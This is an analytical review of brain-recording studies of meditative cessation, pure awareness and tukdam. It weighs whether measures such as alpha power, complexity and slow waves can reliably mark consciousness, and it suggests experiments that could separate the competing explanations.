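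Dozing off is a more ordinary explanation for the changes before the gap. When people with closed eyes begin to fall asleep, alpha fades and theta grows, and a doze of a few seconds can cause a gap in awareness. Dozing explains the period afterwards less well, because someone who wakes from a doze and keeps their eyes closed usually regains alpha quickly, whereas this man's alpha stayed low for about 20 seconds. Opening the eyes also suppresses alpha, but it cannot explain a decline that began long before the blink. The study had no recordings of him dozing, which would have been the most useful comparison.

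The network paper measured how consistently the alpha wave at one electrode led or lagged behind the wave at another. The index runs from 0 (no consistent lead) to 1 (the same site always leads). It excludes waves that arrive at both electrodes at the same time, since these may come from a single source. The average index fell over the last 21.5 seconds before a cessation, was lowest just after it, and then rose steadily. The other frequency bands showed no similar change. The diameter of the alpha network, the longest path through its strongest connections, stayed the same.

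The evidence is stronger for the recovery than for the decline. Over all 37 seconds of usable data before the gap, the decline was not significant (p = 0.08). It was significant (p = 0.024) only in the second half of that period, which has nine data points.

The change in connectivity may not be a separate finding either. As a rhythm fades, noise makes up more of the signal and the rhythm's phase becomes harder to measure, so the connectivity index can fall even if communication between brain areas has not changed.

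### A jump in the measure of criticality

van Lutterveld, Cahaly and colleagues (2026), in *Brain criticality and advanced meditation “cessation” events*, returned to the same 37 events and calculated the exponent for long-range correlations. They treat an exponent of 1 as the critical point and anything above it as supercritical.

The average exponent began to climb about 11 seconds before the blink, stayed high until about 24 seconds after it, and then dropped abruptly. At three electrodes towards the front of the head, the exponent briefly passed 1.

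The team also tried to recover the signal during the cessation by filtering out the blink, which worked for 29 events. The average exponent was 0.86 just before the blink, 0.81 in the two seconds around it and 0.96 in the following two seconds. van Lutterveld and colleagues place the 0.96 inside the cessation and suggest that the brain may be most sensitive to disturbance then. They assume that a cessation typically lasts as long as the 3.6-second delay. But the meditator once pressed the button only 2.1 seconds after the blink, so at least one cessation must have ended by then, and part of the segment they assign to the cessation may have been recorded after he was awake again.

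The exponent may also have risen because alpha was weak. This study analyzed the voltage itself, in pieces of about two seconds, rather than the strength of a rhythm over many seconds. The shortest window was 134 milliseconds, slightly longer than one alpha cycle. A 10 Hz wave repeats every 100 milliseconds, so the method's running total keeps returning to the same place and drifts no further in 500 milliseconds than in 150. This lowers the exponent when alpha is strong, so losing alpha raises it.

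This would explain two results. The exponent was lowest at the back of the head (0.5 to 0.65), where alpha is usually strongest. The team had not seen this gradient in earlier studies and wonders whether advanced meditation produces it. The difference from the control moments was also clearest at the back of the head in the 20 seconds after the gap, when alpha was weakest. The exponent's jump 11 seconds before the blink fits less well, because alpha declined gradually. The team cites this timing difference as evidence that the measures are independent. Slow eye movements before the blink might have contributed to the jump, since slow activity also raises the exponent.

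Even if the exponent does reflect criticality, it doesn't mark the absence of consciousness, because it stayed high for about 20 seconds after the meditator was conscious again. The team had predicted a rise because an earlier study found one under anaesthesia, so by this measure anaesthesia also brings the brain closer to criticality. Maschke and colleagues, who measured the branching ratio and chaoticity, concluded that propofol moves the brain further from it.

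### Traditional claims and the first recordings of extended cessation

An extended cessation lasts long enough for researchers to record the state itself. According to tradition, it should also be outwardly visible. Laukkonen and colleagues quote a Buddhist discourse that compares a monk in this state with a corpse. Bodily, verbal and mental activity have stopped in both, but the monk keeps his heat and vitality. Practitioners describe a stiff, cool body, a slow heartbeat and barely perceptible breathing.

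Laukkonen and colleagues wonder whether extended cessation draws on a dormant capacity for torpor, the energy-saving state of hibernating animals, though they acknowledge there is no evidence that people can enter torpor at will. Their preliminary recording of a 90-minute cessation showed none of the reported bodily changes, so someone can report an extended cessation while their body functions much as usual. The recording doesn't refute claims about cessations lasting several days, because hibernating animals can take days to slow down.

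The same paper describes preliminary EEG data from two laboratories. One set covers the 37 brief cessations. The other comes from a single adept recorded during extended cessation, at rest and during a nap. Alpha was weaker during extended cessation than at rest or during the nap.

Including a nap was a good idea because it allows a comparison with sleep in the same person. But alpha also fades during sleep, so a weak alpha rhythm barely helps show whether this meditator was asleep. The size of the slow waves would be a better indicator of sleep.

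### EEG and MEG in five meditators

*Neuroelectrophysiological correlates of extended cessation of consciousness in advanced meditators* (2025) combined EEG and MEG in five people. Alpha power fell significantly during extended cessation. Neural complexity "tended to increase", which usually means the change was not statistically significant. The paper contrasts this with sleep, anaesthesia and disorders of consciousness, and infers that complexity is not sufficient for consciousness.

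*Neural complexity and extended cessations* (Shinozuka and Sacchet, 2025), an earlier conference poster, compared extended cessation in three meditators with two mentally demanding tasks and found no significant difference in Lempel-Ziv complexity. These three meditators are probably among the five in the larger study, which would then extend the poster rather than replicate it.

With so few people, even perfect agreement would prove little. If complexity were equally likely to rise or fall by chance, it would change in the same direction in all three people a quarter of the time, and in all five people one time in sixteen (p = 0.0625). Five people therefore can't reach the usual 0.05 threshold on direction alone. Analysing many short stretches from each person can produce smaller p values, but these are evidence about the five people more than about meditators in general.

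The inference about consciousness requires only that complexity not fall, though. A non-significant result can't establish this by itself, since a small fall could go unnoticed, but a fall as consistent as the one under propofol would probably have been visible.

Extended cessation is less unusual in this respect than the 2025 paper implies. Breyton and colleagues found a clear fall in only three of five people under xenon, although none of the five reported any experience.

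If the body really is stiff in extended cessation, tense muscles could also add irregular activity to the recording and hide a fall in the brain's own complexity. This is a realistic worry, because Lempel-Ziv complexity measured from the scalp failed completely to identify paralysed volunteers as awake.

### fMRI in three meditators

Yang and colleagues scanned three men aged 32, 46 and 66, who had practised meditation for about 15,000, 9,000 and 35,000 hours respectively. Each tried to stay in extended cessation for three runs of about 15 minutes. The control tasks were silent counting and silent recall.

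Regional homogeneity was higher during cessation in the left visual cortex, nearby posterior areas and brainstem nuclei that regulate the body. It was lower in the insula, which helps turn bodily signals into feelings, and in parts of the prefrontal cortex, the right somatomotor cortex and the hippocampus.

Yang and colleagues conclude that experience can stop without a general suppression of brain activity. Regional homogeneity is a poor test of this conclusion because it doesn't measure how strong the fluctuations are, and Yang and colleagues warn against reading it as a level of activation. Activity could fall everywhere while regional homogeneity rose in some places and fell in others.

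The 66-year-old no longer used the jhānas to enter cessation, and some of his results in deep brain structures and higher cortical areas went in the opposite direction from the group's. The team suggests his method of entry might explain this, but with only three men, it is just as possible that there is no common pattern in those regions.

An earlier version, *Endogenous suspension and reset of consciousness* (Yang, Kadambi and colleagues, 2025), also reported lower connectivity across much of the brain, especially between the brainstem and the cortex. The coarsest eigenmodes were weaker. The principal gradient was stretched out, whereas in jhāna it was flattened, so this could be a real difference between deep absorption and cessation.

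Recording length might also explain the result. The cessation recordings were longer than the control tasks, and the jhāna recordings were shorter. Shorter recordings give noisier correlations, which can flatten the gradient. The published version omits the gradient analysis.

### Comparison with deep sleep, anaesthesia and coma

The table compares the two kinds of cessation with more familiar forms of unconsciousness. A dash means that there is no clear result.

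| Measure | Brief cessation | Extended cessation | Deep sleep | Propofol | Coma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | Weak before, weakest after | Weak | Slow waves dominate | Shifts to the front | Varies |
| Delta | No significant change nearby | — | Very strong | Very strong | Often strong |
| Lempel-Ziv complexity | — | No clear fall | Low | Low | — |
| Criticality | Closer by one measure | — | Subcritical | Measures disagree | — |
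| PCI | — | — | 0.18–0.28 | 0.13–0.30 | — |

Cessation differs most clearly from propofol in its alpha rhythm. Propofol moves alpha to the front of the head, while alpha weakened across the whole head around a brief cessation. Delta would be the best measure for a comparison with deep sleep, but the delta figure for brief cessation covers only the periods before and after it. The team excluded the seconds during the cessation, so the analysis would have missed a single slow wave in that time.

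Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure sleep or anaesthesia in their participants. Except in the case of the adept who took a nap, the comparisons are across different people, equipment and methods of analysis.

Cessation looks much more like conscious meditation. Chowdhury, Bianciardi and colleagues (2025) also found that EEG power fell and complexity rose in a jhāna practitioner, and Pascarella and colleagues found that complexity rose in monks. On their own, the alpha and complexity results for extended cessation give no reason to suspect that the person was unconscious.

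### Whether the meditators were unconscious

If the meditators had no consciousness while their brain activity was at least as complex as in waking, then complexity is not enough for consciousness. *Cessation states*, a paper on electromagnetic theories of consciousness, notes more generally that any theory based on brain activity has to explain why some of that activity continues when experience seems to stop. But the claim that the meditators had no consciousness depends on what they remember, and several other explanations fit their reports.

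#### Experience without memory

The meditators may have experienced something that their brains did not store. The fMRI study offers some support for this, because regional homogeneity fell in the hippocampus, which is essential for forming memories of events. Yang and colleagues interpret the fall as a loss of autobiographical context. They suggest that "experience during EC [extended cessation] becomes less embedded within memory-based reconstruction", which is odd wording for a state without experience.

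Participants could describe their return from cessation in detail. Two said that thought came back first, then bodily sensation and finally inner speech. Memory must have been working by then, so if a memory failure explains the reported absence of consciousness, it must have ended at almost the same time as the cessation. That is possible, because people who forget a dream often remember waking from it.

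#### Bare awareness reported as nothing

A second possibility is that the meditators remained aware, but of so little that they later described the state as nothing. All three participants in the fMRI study described "objectless awareness" as they came out of it. If the whole state were like that, they would have had nothing to distinguish one minute from the next, and fifteen minutes could leave no more memory than one second.

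Meditators can be awake with a nearly empty mind. Hinterberger, Schmidt and colleagues (2014) asked 50 meditators with varying experience to enter "thoughtless emptiness" while staying fully conscious. Their paper, *Decreased electrophysiological activity represents the conscious state of emptiness in meditation*, linked this state to reduced electrical activity in the brain. Later results in *Cognitive Processing and EEG Complexity* suggest that EEG complexity can still be high in this state.

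The main reason to doubt this explanation is that people who report cessation have usually experienced bare awareness too, and insist that the two are different. Laukkonen and colleagues write that bare awareness may occur before or after a cessation but never during it. The meditators' experience gives their judgement some weight, but they can compare bare awareness only with the absence of any memory of the cessation.

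Yang and colleagues argue that their brain data also distinguish cessation from absorption, because regional homogeneity was lower in areas such as the insula, hippocampus and prefrontal cortex. But the overlap is considerable, since their study of 20 meditators in jhāna also found lower values in prefrontal and orbitofrontal areas and higher ones in visual areas. The team recognises that researchers would need to record both states in the same people to separate them properly.

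#### Absence during only part of the recording

The meditators may have been unconscious for some of each run and conscious for the rest. The fMRI questionnaire asked how they typically experience extended cessation, so their answers don't show that they were unconscious throughout every run. A person who lost and regained consciousness several times might remember only one long gap.

Averaging over a whole recording can hide a period without consciousness. Suppose Lempel-Ziv complexity is 0.40 during counting, 0.45 in deep conscious meditation and 0.30 when experience is absent. If a meditator has no experience for five minutes of a 15-minute run and is in deep conscious meditation for the rest, the average is (2/3 × 0.45) + (1/3 × 0.30) = 0.40. This is the same as during counting, although for those five minutes complexity was as low as it might be under an anaesthetic.

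The main analyses of brief cessation excluded most or all of the cessation itself. Even a cessation of three seconds would make up less than 4% of the 80 seconds that the team examined around each event.

#### Complexity that rises because alpha fades

Complexity could also stay high for a reason that has little to do with consciousness. Losing a regular rhythm such as alpha tends to raise Lempel-Ziv complexity, even if the brain is not processing anything more varied. Alpha power fell in every recording of extended cessation for which it was reported.

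Unlike the other explanations, this one is compatible with real unconsciousness, but it limits what the result would refute. Random noise also scores high on Lempel-Ziv complexity, so it was already clear that a high score isn't enough for consciousness. The more interesting claim is that a brain can respond to disturbances in a widespread and varied way while the person experiences nothing, but no published recording of cessation tests it.

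One theory, the entropic brain hypothesis, could accommodate high complexity in an unconscious person. As Atad and colleagues describe it, the hypothesis predicts that consciousness will fade if brain activity becomes too disordered and moves well past the critical point, but they know of no state in which this has happened. Extended cessation would be a candidate if its complexity were clearly higher than in the deepest conscious meditation. So far, its complexity has shown only a tendency to exceed the control level, and ordinary meditation also increases complexity.

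### Tests that could separate the explanations

The most direct test would be to interrupt the meditator at unexpected moments with a signal that ends the cessation, then ask only about the few seconds before it. Sleep researchers use a similar method when they wake people at random and ask what was just going through their minds.

That makes forgetting much less of a problem, because short-term memory can survive when long-term memory fails, as it does under some sedatives. If the meditators experienced something without storing it, at least some of them should be able to say what it was. If they were in bare awareness, careful questions might help them distinguish "I was there and it was empty" from "I wasn't there". The interviewer should not know whether the person had been in jhāna, cessation or sleep, because meditators who value cessation have a reason to describe it in the traditional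 way.

Researchers could also test the traditional claim that only a signal chosen beforehand can rouse the meditator, by mixing that signal at random with similar sounds. If only the chosen signal roused the meditator, the brain must have kept telling sounds apart. This wouldn't prove that the meditator consciously heard them, since sleeping people also respond selectively to their own names.

Brain responses to sounds would help show when the state changes. An early response, such as the mismatch negativity, is weak evidence of consciousness. But responses that disappeared for several minutes and then returned would suggest that the run contained more than one state. Researchers could also play words and later test whether the meditators recognise them more often than chance. Recognition would show that their brains could still form memories, which would make experience without memory less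 likely.

Some of the work can be done with existing recordings. Plotting complexity minute by minute would show whether a run contains separate high and low periods. Comparing the recordings with scrambled copies, as was done for jhāna, would show whether the loss of alpha explains the complexity results.

PCI would test the second premise much better than Lempel-Ziv complexity does, because it measures how the brain responds when magnetic pulses disturb it. The pulses click and tap the scalp, so meditators would need to practise with them, and researchers would have to check that the pulses did not end the state. Researchers should record PCI in each person awake, in jhāna, in cessation and in deep sleep.

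| Explanation | Answer after an unexpected interruption | Likely PCI |
|---|---|---|
| No experience | Nothing | Low if complexity tracks consciousness, high if it is insufficient |
| Experience without lasting memory | Often something from the last few seconds | High |
| Bare awareness | Awake but empty | High |
| Absence for part of the run | Different answers at different times | Changes during the run |

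A PCI below the 0.31 cutoff would support the meditators' reports. It would also remove the supposed counterexample, because the brain's responses would be simple even though its spontaneous activity looked complex.

A high PCI would be harder to interpret. Researchers set the cutoff by testing people whose reports they accepted, so they can't use it to determine whether the report or the score is right when the two disagree. A sceptic could say that the meditator was conscious and forgot. That explanation would be much less convincing if PCI stayed high throughout the run and, across dozens of interruptions in several people, no one reported any experience from even a second earlier.

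## Awareness with almost no content

Some meditators describe a state in which thoughts, images, the body and the sense of being someone fade, as they do before a cessation, but awareness remains. They later remember having been awake. Different traditions call this pure awareness, pure consciousness or pure presence. Philosophers also use "minimal phenomenal experience", a term that Jennifer Windt introduced and Thomas Metzinger adopted for what may be the simplest kind of conscious experience.

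Metzinger's working hypothesis is that such an experience includes no sense of time, location, doing anything or being a particular person with a past. Meditators often describe what remains as silent, clear and very wakeful. Many also call it luminous, though they don't necessarily mean they saw a light. Some say the awareness seemed to know itself. The experience can be very brief, with ordinary thoughts and sensations before and after.

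### The questionnaire

Gamma and Metzinger (2021), in *The Minimal Phenomenal Experience questionnaire (MPE-92M)*, tried to describe the state in more detail. They took 92 questions from contemplative literature and from work with advanced practitioners, most of them in the Vipassana and Zen traditions. Metzinger invited committed meditators to an online survey and asked them to pass it on. Of the 2,466 people who answered the opening question, 2,257 (91.5%) said they had experienced pure awareness. That figure reflects who received the invitation, so it doesn't measure how common the experience is.

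The analysis covered 1,403 people who had answered at least 86 of the 92 questions. Their median age was 52, and they had meditated for a median of ten years. Each chose one experience of pure awareness and answered the questions about it on a slider from 0 to 100. For alertness, 0 meant unconscious, 50 meant normal daytime alertness and 100 meant much more alert than normal.

Gamma and Metzinger then used factor analysis, which groups questions whose answers tend to rise and fall together across people. They settled on 12 groups, or factors. Internal consistency measures how closely the answers within a factor agree, with a maximum of 1.

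| Factor | The question most closely tied to it asks about | Internal consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Time, Effort and Desire | The passage of time | 0.79 |
| Peace, Bliss and Silence | Feeling relaxed | 0.82 |
| Self-Knowledge, Autonomous Cognizance and Insight | An experience that knows itself | 0.70 |
| Wakeful Presence | A sense of "now" | 0.67 |
| Pure Awareness in Dream and Sleep | Dreamless deep sleep | 0.52 |
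| Luminosity | Non-visual brightness | 0.76 |
| Thoughts and Feelings | Thoughts | 0.81 |
| Emptiness and Non-egoic Self-awareness | Emptiness or a void | 0.65 |
| Sensory Perception in Body and Space | Perceiving surrounding objects | 0.71 |
| Touching World and Self | Non-tactile "self-touch" | 0.72 |
| Mental Agency | Being able to control attention | 0.74 |
| Witness Consciousness | A passive observer | 0.82 |

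The table shows how the experiences differed, not what pure awareness consists of, because factor analysis doesn't detect what experiences have in common. If everyone had rated wakefulness at exactly 90, wakefulness would not have appeared in any factor, although it would have been the best candidate for an essential feature. The factors for thoughts, time and perception exist because some people reported a lot of these things and others very little, so many of the experiences were far from empty.

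The question closest to the philosophical issue was whether awareness itself had been the only content of awareness. This question did not form its own factor or clearly belong to another. Its strongest link, with sensory perception, was weak and negative (−0.30).

The 12 factors account for only 44% of the variation in the answers. The model also fitted poorly when each question could belong to only one factor, scoring 0.71 on a fit index for which 0.95 is usually considered good. Gamma and Metzinger call the model tentative and say other samples may not reproduce it.

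To check reliability, the questionnaire included two nearly identical questions about "radiance". About half of the participants gave answers within 10 points of each other. If people had moved both sliders at random, about 19% would have given answers that close, and more if the random answers had clustered at the ends of the scale as the real ones did. The answers therefore carry information, but one person's rating of one quality is not very precise.

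Questionnaires may also be too imprecise to pair with brain recordings. Bownds (2026) describes an MEG study of meditators whose sense of self dissolved. Brain changes correlated with a measure of the experience based on detailed interviews, but not with scores on a standard questionnaire. The questionnaire's "oceanic boundlessness" score was almost unrelated to the interview measure (r = 0.06). Gamma and Metzinger used a different questionnaire, but it has not been similarly tested against brain data.

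### Pure presence in Vajrayana and Zen meditators

In *Neural correlates of pure presence* (2024), Melanie Boly and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin looked for a brain pattern specific to the state. According to Tiny Blue Dot, the foundation funding the project, only a few long-term meditators can reach the state reliably, and fMRI scanners are poorly suited to deep absorption. The team therefore recorded EEG from 256 electrodes while meditators were on retreat. The participants came from the Vajrayana (Tibetan) and Zen traditions and reported reaching pure presence towards the end of the retreat.

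The main comparison was between pure presence and mind-wandering during the same meditation, which is better than comparing meditators with other people or with a different task. In both traditions, EEG power was lower in pure presence across a broad range of frequencies, most consistently in the gamma band from 30 to 45 Hz. The fall in gamma was widespread, but was estimated to be strongest in the posteromedial cortex, near the midline at the back of the brain. Broadband power was also lower than when the same people watched or imagined a film, thought actively or practised open monitoring.

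But gamma rose when they visualized images or recited mantras. This may explain why these results differ so much from those of the 2004 gamma study, in which Tibetan practitioners were generating intense feelings of compassion.

Boly and colleagues interpret low gamma as a sign that the cortex is awake but broadly inactive, as integrated information theory predicts for this state. A fall in gamma is consistent with neurons firing less, but the fall is relative, and scalp recordings can't show that most neurons were nearly silent. The foundation says the project aims to "establish" that vivid consciousness can occur while most of the relevant neurons fire at low background levels, and Tononi, who devised the theory, is a co-author. Neither fact makes the result wrong, but a replication by sceptics would be valuable.

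Muscle relaxation is another possible cause. If the face relaxes as thoughts subside, scalp gamma would fall even if brain activity did not change. A summary by the Institute of Noetic Sciences, a Californian organisation that also studies psychic phenomena, lists reduced muscle activity and slow or suspended breathing among the most consistent signs of "transcendent" meditation. If slow breathing also raised carbon dioxide, the two effects together could reduce power across much of the frequency range.

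MEG recordings of concentration meditation provide some indirect support for a change in the brain. Pascarella and colleagues found that gamma and beta both fell in Theravada monks, mainly in occipital and parietal regions, which are far from the facial muscles. However, nobody established that the monks had reached pure awareness.

### Pure awareness in Transcendental Meditation

In September 2026, news reports announced a neural signature of pure awareness, based on *Distilling the neurophenomenological signatures of pure awareness during Transcendental Meditation*, by Chandia-Jorquera and colleagues. Transcendental Meditation (TM) is a standardized practice in which people silently repeat a mantra without trying to concentrate. Its teachers say that the mantra fades by itself and leaves awareness without thoughts.

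Researchers recorded EEG in 33 experienced practitioners of Transcendental Meditation (TM) and in matched controls who counted silently. Participants also traced how the intensity of their experience had changed over the session. The TM group reported stronger pure awareness than the controls, with more variation over time. The strength of this awareness did not depend on years of practice, which fits the claim that the technique needs little skill. It could also mean that practitioners learn early what they are supposed to experience.

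The researchers then used a computer program to try to distinguish TM from the other conditions using many features of the EEG. The most useful features depended entirely on which condition TM was compared with.

| Comparison | Most useful | Least useful |
|---|---|---|
| TM and counting | Entropy and the non-rhythmic background | Connectivity based on steady phase differences |
| TM and the same people's rest | Low-frequency connectivity | Entropy contributed very little |

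Chandia-Jorquera and colleagues conclude that during pure awareness the brain signal is more varied than in ordinary thinking and shows more slow synchronization than at rest. But if entropy hardly differs between TM and rest in the same people, the higher entropy may not be specific to pure awareness. Perhaps counting makes brain activity unusually regular, and almost any task-free condition would look more varied. The people who counted were also a different group from the meditators, so some of the contrast could reflect lasting differences between the groups.

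Both comparisons also treat the practice as a whole, so a feature that distinguishes TM from rest might reflect the mantra rather than the awareness that is supposed to remain when the mantra fades. A more direct test would compare moments of strong and weak pure awareness within one person's session, which is possible because the participants traced their experience over time.

Earlier TM research points to strong alpha activity. In a study described by *The Neuroscience of Religious and Spiritual Practices*, alpha waves at different electrodes became more closely coordinated within a minute of starting TM than during rest with closed eyes. Breathing slowed and skin conductance fell. Another study located the extra alpha in the medial prefrontal and anterior cingulate cortex, near the midline at the front of the brain. Beautiful Minds' *Transcendental Meditation* cautions that this literature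 comes largely from one centre at Maharishi International University, which has institutional ties to the TM movement.

It is therefore too early to say that these states share one neural signature. Power fell broadly during pure presence, while TM researchers emphasize strong, coordinated alpha. Walter and Hinterberger found a more complex signal during "thoughtless emptiness" than during rest with closed eyes, but Chandia-Jorquera and colleagues found that entropy hardly distinguished TM from rest. The studies used different methods and may have examined different states. Similar words, such as "pure" and "empty", are not evidence that two traditions produce the same experience.

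### Awake, drowsy or asleep

A simpler explanation for reports of near-empty awareness is that the person was half asleep. This is a serious possibility for people who sit still with their eyes closed and think less and less.

Boly and colleagues compared pure presence with dreamless sleep and found much less delta power (1–4 Hz) in pure presence. Together with the reports of vividness, this is good evidence that the meditators were not in deep sleep. It is weaker evidence against drowsiness, because the lightest stage of sleep also lacks large delta waves. Recordings of the same meditators as they doze off would be a stricter comparison.

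The broad fall in power is weak evidence against dozing, which usually strengthens theta. The comparison with open monitoring also shows that the fall was not simply an effect of sitting in meditation.

For TM, the strong, coordinated alpha is evidence against sleep. The slower breathing and lower skin conductance show only that the body is calm, which is also true of a drowsy person. The increase in low-frequency connectivity over rest could even be a sign of sleepiness. But drowsiness should make the signal more regular than it is during counting, and TM made it less regular. TM also left little trace in the rest period that followed, unlike counting. A nap might leave someone groggy, so this slightly favours wakefulness, although experienced practitioners may have been in a similar state before and after.

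People who aren't meditating also report having had nothing in mind. Discover Magazine's *What’s Going On Inside Your Brain When Your Mind Goes Blank?* describes a review of 80 articles on "mind blanking" and notes that some scientists regard it as a form of drowsiness. In a study of 62 volunteers reported in Nautilus' *Here’s What Happens to Your Brain When Your Mind Goes Blank* (2026), parts of the brain seemed to enter a sleep-like state at such moments, even though the volunteers were awake. Researchers could look for the same local activity when meditators report pure awareness. If they found it, the meditators' feeling of heightened clarity would need another explanation. Its absence would mean that pure awareness and mind blanking differ in the brain as well as in how people describe them.

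None of these measures shows that a person was aware at a particular moment. Asking meditators to respond to faint sounds would help less here than in jhāna, because listening for a sound adds content to the experience.

Some practitioners say that pure awareness also occurs in dreamless sleep, a state the TM movement calls "witnessing sleep". If they are right, pure awareness does not require low delta power. According to Embodied Philosophy's *Transcendental Experiences During Meditation Practice*, people who report witnessing sleep have alpha activity alongside the usual delta waves. The alpha could accompany awareness, but it also appears in the deep sleep of some people with chronic pain or poor sleep, so those who report witnessing sleep might only have been partly awake.

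Gamma and Metzinger treat their sleep factor as preliminary support for pure awareness in dreamless sleep, but the evidence is weak. The factor has the lowest internal consistency of the twelve. People who scored high on it tended to score lower on wakeful presence (−0.29) and higher on time, effort and desire (0.35), and questions about memories, planning and pain were also weakly associated with it. These associations are odd for a measure of pure awareness. One possible reason is careless answering, because people who left their sliders near the middle would have given unusually high ratings to everything that most participants had denied.

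### Whether any experience is free of content

Even if the meditators were fully awake, their experience may have had content. Wakeful presence includes a sense of "here" and "now", which seems to be an experience of place and time. Peace and bliss are feelings. A meditator who remembers vastness or silence remembers something about what the state was like. Even awareness of awareness appears to have an object.

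Variation between reports strengthens this objection. If all content were absent, nothing in the experience could distinguish one instance from another. Yet descriptions of the states sought in Shamatha, TM and Stillness Meditation differ considerably, even though academics have called all of these states contentless. In many cases, perhaps most, some content seems to remain. Defenders can reply that people describe the same state through different doctrines, or confuse it with the moments before and after. Both explanations are plausible, but they also make the reports weaker evidence that the state had no content.

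*Psychedelics, Meditation, and Self-Consciousness* proposes that this state is deep absorption in which the brain shuts out almost all sensory input, and that it uncovers nothing special. The paper is arguing against the philosopher Miri Albahari, who argues that a "witness-consciousness" is present in every experience and has a character of its own, so it can remain when everything else has gone. The absorption account needs fewer assumptions than Albahari's, but it does not explain why people in this state feel intensely awake rather than feeling nothing.

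Gamma and Metzinger allow pure awareness to occur together with thoughts or perceptions. They treat it as a category with blurred edges, in which some cases are more typical than others, as a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin. They use "full-absorption episode" for the extreme case, in which pure awareness is the only quality that the person can later report. Other qualities may still have been present, since the person couldn't report a faint bodily feeling that left no memory. A forgotten experience could be mistaken for a cessation for the same reason.

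Researchers disagree about what remains when awareness has almost no content. *Reducing and deducing the structures of consciousness through meditation* compares several proposals. Metzinger thinks the experience may be the brain's model of its own basic level of alertness. If so, it does have content, because it represents how awake the organism is. A second proposal is that a background awareness keeps track of how a person is attending, without expressing this in anything like a sentence. A third is that awareness represents nothing, not even itself. Only this version would threaten theories of consciousness based on representation. In *Pure consciousness reveals a boundless reality beyond objects*, the philosopher Itay Shani goes further and argues that the state is awareness of a boundless reality. But an experience can feel boundless without revealing anything boundless.

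Much of this dispute depends on what "content" means. If it means objects such as sounds, thoughts and bodily sensations, an experience with almost none is credible, and one with none at all is possible. If it means any quality that makes an experience feel one way rather than another, an experience without content would feel like nothing, and it is hard to see how it would differ from unconsciousness. The experiences meditators call contentless usually have content in this second sense, since meditators describe them as clear and wakeful.

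Researchers can't yet use brain data to distinguish an empty experience from a nearly empty one. Boly and colleagues found that pure presence accompanied by faint perceptions or bliss had a similar EEG pattern to pure presence without them, which suggests that emptiness is a matter of degree. The Nature of Mind Research Project plans to follow meditators through a traditional three-year retreat with EEG, fMRI and detailed reports. This could at least show whether the brain changes as a person's experience of awareness changes.

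### Tukdam

Tibetan Buddhists believe that some practitioners remain in a very subtle state of awareness after clinical death, a meditation called *tukdam*. *Life in Suspension with Death* lists the traditional signs, which include supple skin, warmth around the heart and a delay in decomposition that may last for days or weeks. In *No Detectable Electroencephalographic Activity After Clinical Declaration of Death*, Lott, Yeshi and colleagues (2021) recorded EEG from 13 people in India who were said to be in tukdam and could analyse seven of the recordings. They played tones and clicks to test for responses in the cortex and brainstem. Living people recorded under similar field conditions responded to both, but the team found no response and no recognizable brain activity in any of the dead. This is evidence against brain activity strong enough to detect at the scalp at the time of recording.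 However, the earliest recording began 26 hours after death and the others three to five days after, so the study cannot rule out activity in the first day. Signals from deep in the brainstem may also have been too weak to reach the electrodes. The team did not test whether the bodies decomposed unusually slowly. The results do not support the idea of awareness without a working brain either, because any dead body would be expected to show no EEG activity, and a person in tukdam never comes back to report an experience.

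## What the cases imply for dynamical signatures of consciousness

In pure presence, meditators feel wide awake while much of the cortex seems to be quiet, which seems to count against the claim that consciousness needs lively brain activity. Extended cessation seems to count against the claim that lively brain activity guarantees consciousness, because meditators report no experience even though the EEG looks much as it does in waking. How much these cases prove against a theory depends on the theory's exact claims.

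### Necessary, sufficient and merely useful features

A feature of brain activity is not necessary for consciousness if even one conscious person lacks it, and not sufficient if even one unconscious person has it. If people in extended cessation are unconscious and their brain activity is complex, complexity is not sufficient for consciousness, but it could still be necessary.

If "large slow waves mean unconsciousness" is read as saying that the waves are sufficient for unconsciousness, only evidence of a conscious person with large slow waves can refute it. Alpha coma, in which patients are unconscious without large slow waves, is consistent with the claim.

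A clinical marker of consciousness can be useful without being necessary or sufficient for it. Suppose 30 of 100 unresponsive patients are conscious, and a test for the marker is positive in 27 of those 30 and in 7 of the other 70. Although the test misses three conscious patients and is positive in seven unconscious ones, a positive result raises the probability that a patient is conscious from 30% to 79%, and a negative result lowers it to about 5%.

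The table sorts the main cases by brain activity and by evidence of experience, with a rough grade for how secure each entry is.

| | Evidence of experience | No evidence of experience |
|---|---|---|
| Slow, uniform or weak activity | Angelman syndrome, awake (secure); pure presence (moderate); jhāna with very large infraslow waves (weak) | Propofol (moderate); deep sleep (moderate) |
| Fast or varied activity | Ordinary waking (secure); jhāna with higher complexity (moderate) | Alpha coma (moderate); extended cessation (weak) |

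Each entry combines a brain measurement with a judgement about experience, and it is only as secure as the weaker of the two. The measurement is the weaker part for the infraslow waves, because the voltage may come from the skin. For extended cessation, the weakness is mainly in the judgement, because a meditator who had an experience and forgot it would give the same report as one who had none.

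Even in familiar cases such as non-REM sleep and general anaesthesia, we cannot be sure that people are unconscious. Frohlich and colleagues cite a study in which people woken from non-REM sleep, which includes the lighter stages, usually reported that something had been going through their minds. They also note that 0.1–0.2% of patients remember being aware under general anaesthesia, and that far more respond to commands after the drug has taken effect.

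### Large slow waves as a sign of unconsciousness

Frohlich and colleagues describe the link between large delta waves and unconsciousness as an old and widespread belief. *Connectivity differences between consciousness and unconsciousness in non-rapid eye movement sleep* gives a more careful version, which attributes the extra delta activity of unconscious people to neurons switching together between up and down states. On this view, the neurons' silence during down states disrupts consciousness, and the delta wave on the scalp is only a symptom.

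Delta power can be a good marker within one setting. In *Network Properties in Transitions of Consciousness during Propofol-induced Sedation*, it rose as people lost consciousness and fell as they regained it. Experiments that change delta waves also provide some evidence of a link between these waves and alertness. Magnetic stimulation of the left prefrontal cortex before sleep increased both delta power and the proportion of deep sleep early in the night. In rats, electrical stimulation deep in the brain reduced delta power after a seizure and made the animals more alert. But stimulation affects many circuits at once, so it could have changed delta power and alertness separately.

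Dennison's infraslow waves, the meditation case, would be a striking counterexample if they came from the cortex. But they would add little to the argument, because children with Angelman syndrome already show that a person can be conscious with very large delta waves. *Paradoxical pharmacological dissociations result from drugs that enhance delta oscillations* adds examples from several classes of drugs, including some that treat epilepsy and some that block acetylcholine, a chemical messenger in the brain.

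An eight-second wave may not be a valid counterexample to a theory about delta waves. Scientific American's *Superslow Brain Waves May Play a Critical Role in Consciousness* describes experiments by Marcus Raichle's team, who found infraslow waves travelling through the cortical layers of awake mice. The waves changed direction under anaesthesia. The team considers them distinct from delta waves, so the theory need not apply to them.

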